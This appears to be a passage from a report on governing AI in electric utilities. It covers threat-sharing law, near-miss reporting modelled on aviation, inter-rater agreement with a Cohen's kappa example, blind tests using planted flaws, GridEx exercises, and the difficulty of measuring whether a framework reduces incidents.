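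Companies have also set up their own forum, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure. Its members include Duke Energy, American Electric Power and Southern Company, according to T&D World's *Cross-Industry Response*. Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs* reported that in November the alliance added six sectors to its existing six and published guidance for executives on AI-driven attacks. The guidance does not cover mistakes by a utility's own systems. The alliance also exchanges information with the sharing centres of several industries, which could help a utility whose AI supplier also serves hospitals or water companies.

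### Legal protection that keeps expiring

US companies that share threat information rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act limits their liability, exempts the sharing from antitrust law and restricts how regulators can use what they share. It also exempts the information from public records requests, according to Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025). The protection covers both publicly owned and private utilities.

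The Act expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that autumn, let it lapse briefly again early in 2026, and then extended it to 30 September 2026. A stopgap law now keeps it in force until 11 December. Utilities and banks want it extended to 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to address free speech concerns. Industry groups told Congress that Gold Eagle also depends on the Act.

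It is hard to tell how much the lapses reduced sharing. According to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026), the 2025 lapse had little effect. Short extensions are still awkward for a working group. The founders of SAFERai.power committed for two years, but Congress has recently extended the Act by only a few months at a time. Members could sign confidentiality agreements with each other, but these can't stop a customer from suing or exempt anyone from antitrust law.

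The Act also covers only threats and defences against them, so it probably does not protect a finding that a forecast fails in hot weather with no attacker involved. A framework group should take legal advice before assuming that the Act protects all its members' findings.

Until March 2025, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council let companies and officials discuss sensitive problems without holding open meetings. After the Department of Homeland Security ended the council, some sectors stopped discussing certain issues with the government, industry representatives told a sister publication of Smart Cities Dive.

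The replacement, ANCHOR-CI, arrived in July 2026. CISA manages it and appoints its members, and it has separate councils for individual sectors, industries and regions, and for threats that cross sectors. CyberScoop reports that it will handle exemptions from transparency laws differently than its predecessor did. According to Executive Gov, its authority lasts two years unless the Homeland Security secretary extends it. Without an extension, it would end in 2028, the year EPRI plans to hand SAFERai.power to a long-term steward.

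### Europe and Britain

Europe has its own information-sharing centre for energy, EE-ISAC, which brings together utilities, suppliers and researchers. Under the NIS2 directive, companies can also voluntarily report near misses, defined as events that could have compromised data or services but did not. A voluntary report can't create obligations that the company would not otherwise have had. This addresses one reason companies stay silent, the fear of new obligations, more directly than the US arrangements do, though only for security events.

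Britain's approach depends more on government. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Energy sector cyber security strategy* (2026) is a joint plan with the energy regulator, the system operator and the National Cyber Security Centre. It promises wider information sharing and more security clearances for industry staff, because too few have them. An engineer without clearance may know that a warning exists but not what to look for.

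### What aviation does differently

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA pilots.

The US aviation regulator responded in 1976 by paying NASA to run a confidential reporting system. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends an account to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts can ask for more details, then remove names and publish what others need to know. The regulator doesn't use the reports as evidence for penalties. It also usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

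An energy version of aviation's near-miss reporting system could send reports to a national laboratory, which can't fine a utility, instead of to a part of NERC. NERC could then treat a prompt report as a reason for leniency. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation because there are few large grid operators, so readers would know who reported a problem with a battery forecast in Texas even without a name. Near misses would also be harder to detect. Pilots usually notice that they nearly hit something, but an AI agent can ignore an attacker's planted instruction for months without anyone noticing the attempt.

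Utilities would have to find many of their near misses in logs, which can record each command that a fixed rule blocks and each draft work order that a dispatcher rejects. If ten utilities with the same battery model each saw one unexplained blocked command in a week, none would have much reason to investigate, but a centre that received all ten records might have reason to.

### Do two teams reach the same rating?

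Testing a framework, unlike testing an AI system, means checking whether the people who use it reach consistent and correct judgements, and whether their systems then cause fewer problems.

Suppose two teams independently use a draft framework to rate the same 40 AI uses as high or low risk:

| | Team B: high | Team B: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A: high | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Team A: low | 4 | 18 | 22 |
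| Total | 16 | 24 | 40 |

They agree on 12 + 18 = 30 uses, or 75%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Team A rated 45% of the uses high and team B rated 40% high, so if each had spread its ratings at random, they would have agreed on

0.45 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.18 + 0.33 = 0.51

or 51% of the uses. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the teams achieved:

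κ = (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. By a common rule of thumb, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement. With only 40 uses, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

The correction matters most when nearly every use is low risk. For example, two teams might rate 40 uses and agree that 36 are low risk and one is high. If only team A rated two of the others high and only team B rated the third high, the teams would agree on 93% of the uses. Kappa would be only about 0.36, because they would agree on just one of the four uses that either team rated high.

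A group that scored 0.49 should go through the ten disagreements with both teams to find which answers differed. Perhaps seven arose because one team rated a tool, such as the outage agent, for an ordinary day and the other rated it for a storm. The framework could then tell assessors to rate each tool for the worst conditions in which the utility will use it. New teams should test the new wording on new uses, since the original teams would remember the discussion.

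Until agreement improves, any use that two teams rate differently should get the higher rating. In this example, 22 uses would count as high risk, compared with 18 or 16 if only one team had done the work. The extra reviews take more work, but giving a dangerous agent the safeguards meant for a harmless one would be worse. Regulators should not yet attach legal duties to the rating, because a utility could hire the more lenient team.

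Pilots need a similar design. If each utility in SAFERai.power's pilots assesses only its own AI, differences in ratings could come from either the systems or the assessors, and nobody will know which. Three utilities that use the same product could each assess their own installation and one other, so that two teams rate each one. If both teams agree about each installation but the three installations get different ratings, the ratings probably reflect real differences, such as one utility giving the product write access.

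### Planting flaws on purpose

Two teams can also agree and both be wrong. If both followed the Cognito workbook's scoring, for example, both could give a low risk rating to the mobile tool that mistakes live equipment for dead.

A working group can check for this by giving assessors systems with known flaws. A laboratory could prepare 30 risk files, each with a matching test system, and put one serious flaw in each of 20 pairs. One flaw might be an agent account that can edit every work order although the file describes it as read-only. Another might be load readings that are 15 minutes old when the supplier tested the model with 10-second readings. The assessors would not know which pairs were flawed, and their results on the ten clean pairs would show how often they raise false alarms.

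If assessors found 14 of the 20 flaws, the detection rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 88%. The group would learn more from the six missed flaws than from the rate. For example, if assessors missed a flaw because they never opened the agent's account to check its permissions, the framework should require that check instead of accepting the supplier's description.

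Some teams should do the same exercise without the framework. Experienced engineers might find 13 of the 20 flaws that way, in which case the framework would have added little for them. It might still help less experienced teams, so the group should compare results with and without the framework separately for each level of experience.

The flaws should come from reports of real incidents and near misses rather than from the people who wrote the framework, who would pick problems they had already thought of. A hired attacker could add some that nobody has reported yet. The group needs to keep the flawed files secret and replace them regularly, or suppliers will learn to pass that set.

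Blind trials are useful partly because they can expose embarrassing failures. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The screeners had procedures and training, but checking their paperwork would not have shown how often the screening failed.

### Exercises across the whole industry

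GridEx, the largest security exercise for the North American electricity industry, could test what people do when an AI system fails during an emergency, which file reviews can't show. E-ISAC runs it every two years. More than 370 organisations took part in November 2025, up from over 250 in 2023, according to SecurityWeek. Most respond to a simulated crisis from their own sites, while senior executives and officials discuss a larger emergency together. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) reported that the 2025 scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats.

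The next exercise is due in 2027, when EPRI should have at least a late draft of its framework. The organisers could simulate a forecasting service used by many players starting to underestimate demand, and measure how long each organisation takes to notice, switch to its fallback and warn the others. This would also test whether the sharing channels work fast enough during an attack. The organisers could compare players using the draft framework with the rest, although those that volunteer to use it are probably better prepared anyway.

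Finding problems in an exercise is easier than fixing them. After GridEx VII, Manny Cancel, then head of E-ISAC, told reporters that lessons learned were no use unless people put them into practice, according to Daily Energy Insider. E-ISAC was preparing an action plan for its recommendations. The simplest way to check a fix would be to repeat part of an earlier scenario and see whether the same problem recurs.

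Two years is also a long wait between tests. The Energy Department's security plan includes setting a baseline for annual training and exercises. CISA is preparing discussion exercises on isolating compromised systems and restoring operations, but its acting director gave no launch date in October, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises*. A utility could run its own smaller drill during any quiet night shift.

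### Did earlier frameworks reduce incidents?

The evidence that earlier security frameworks reduced incidents is weak. FERC's audits check whether companies follow the CIP standards but don't measure whether compliant companies suffer fewer intrusions. Cyberattacks rarely cause blackouts anywhere, so years without such a blackout are only slight evidence that the standards work.

The British energy strategy credits the 2018 NIS regulations with significant improvements in cybersecurity, and ministers' deadlines with a significant increase in resilience. These judgements, made partly by the bodies responsible for the rules, are about how well companies have prepared, not how many attacks succeeded.

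The British government has also cited insurance data showing that organisations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, a basic security scheme, make 92% fewer claims. Counting claims comes closer to measuring harm, but organisations that seek the certificate may already be more careful than others, and the scheme covers ordinary office security, not control rooms.

Reliability rules provide a useful comparison because bad weather tests them almost every winter. FERC and NERC reviewed how the US grid coped with two storms in early 2026. T&D World's *FERC, NERC Review Finds Bulk-Power System Improvements* (2026) reports that generator failures were similar in scale to those of January 2025 and that there were improvements over earlier winter storms. The review credited the new cold-weather standards, earlier preparation by generators, and emergency orders from the Energy Secretary. Because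 these all applied at once and storms differ, comparing the storms can't show how much the standards achieved.

A before-and-after comparison would be even harder to interpret for AI, because both the models and the attackers change every few months. Comparing utilities that adopt a framework with those that don't avoids that problem but creates others, such as differences in the share of incidents each group detects. Suppose adopters have 10 incidents and detect 80% of them, while a similar group without the framework has 20 and detects 30%. The adopters would report eight incidents and the others six, so a framework that halved the number of incidents would appear to have increased it.

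Serious incidents are also too rare to show quickly whether a framework works. If 2% of utilities had one each year and the framework cut this to 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 utility-years of data with the framework and the same amount without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 100 utilities in each group, that would take 23 years.

Measuring more common weaknesses would show sooner whether a framework works. If outside testers found an unrecorded change of model at 30% of utilities without the framework and 15% of those with it, about 120 utilities in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The testers would have to check both groups equally thoroughly, and unrecorded changes are only a rough guide to serious harm.

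The fairest comparison would draw lots for the order in which utilities adopt the framework, since not all of them can start at once. If 60 utilities wanted to adopt it and trainers could handle only 20 a quarter, those still waiting would be a comparison group that was just as willing to adopt it. The organisers would have to draw the lots before training began, because otherwise the most eager utilities would go first and the comparison would again favour the framework.
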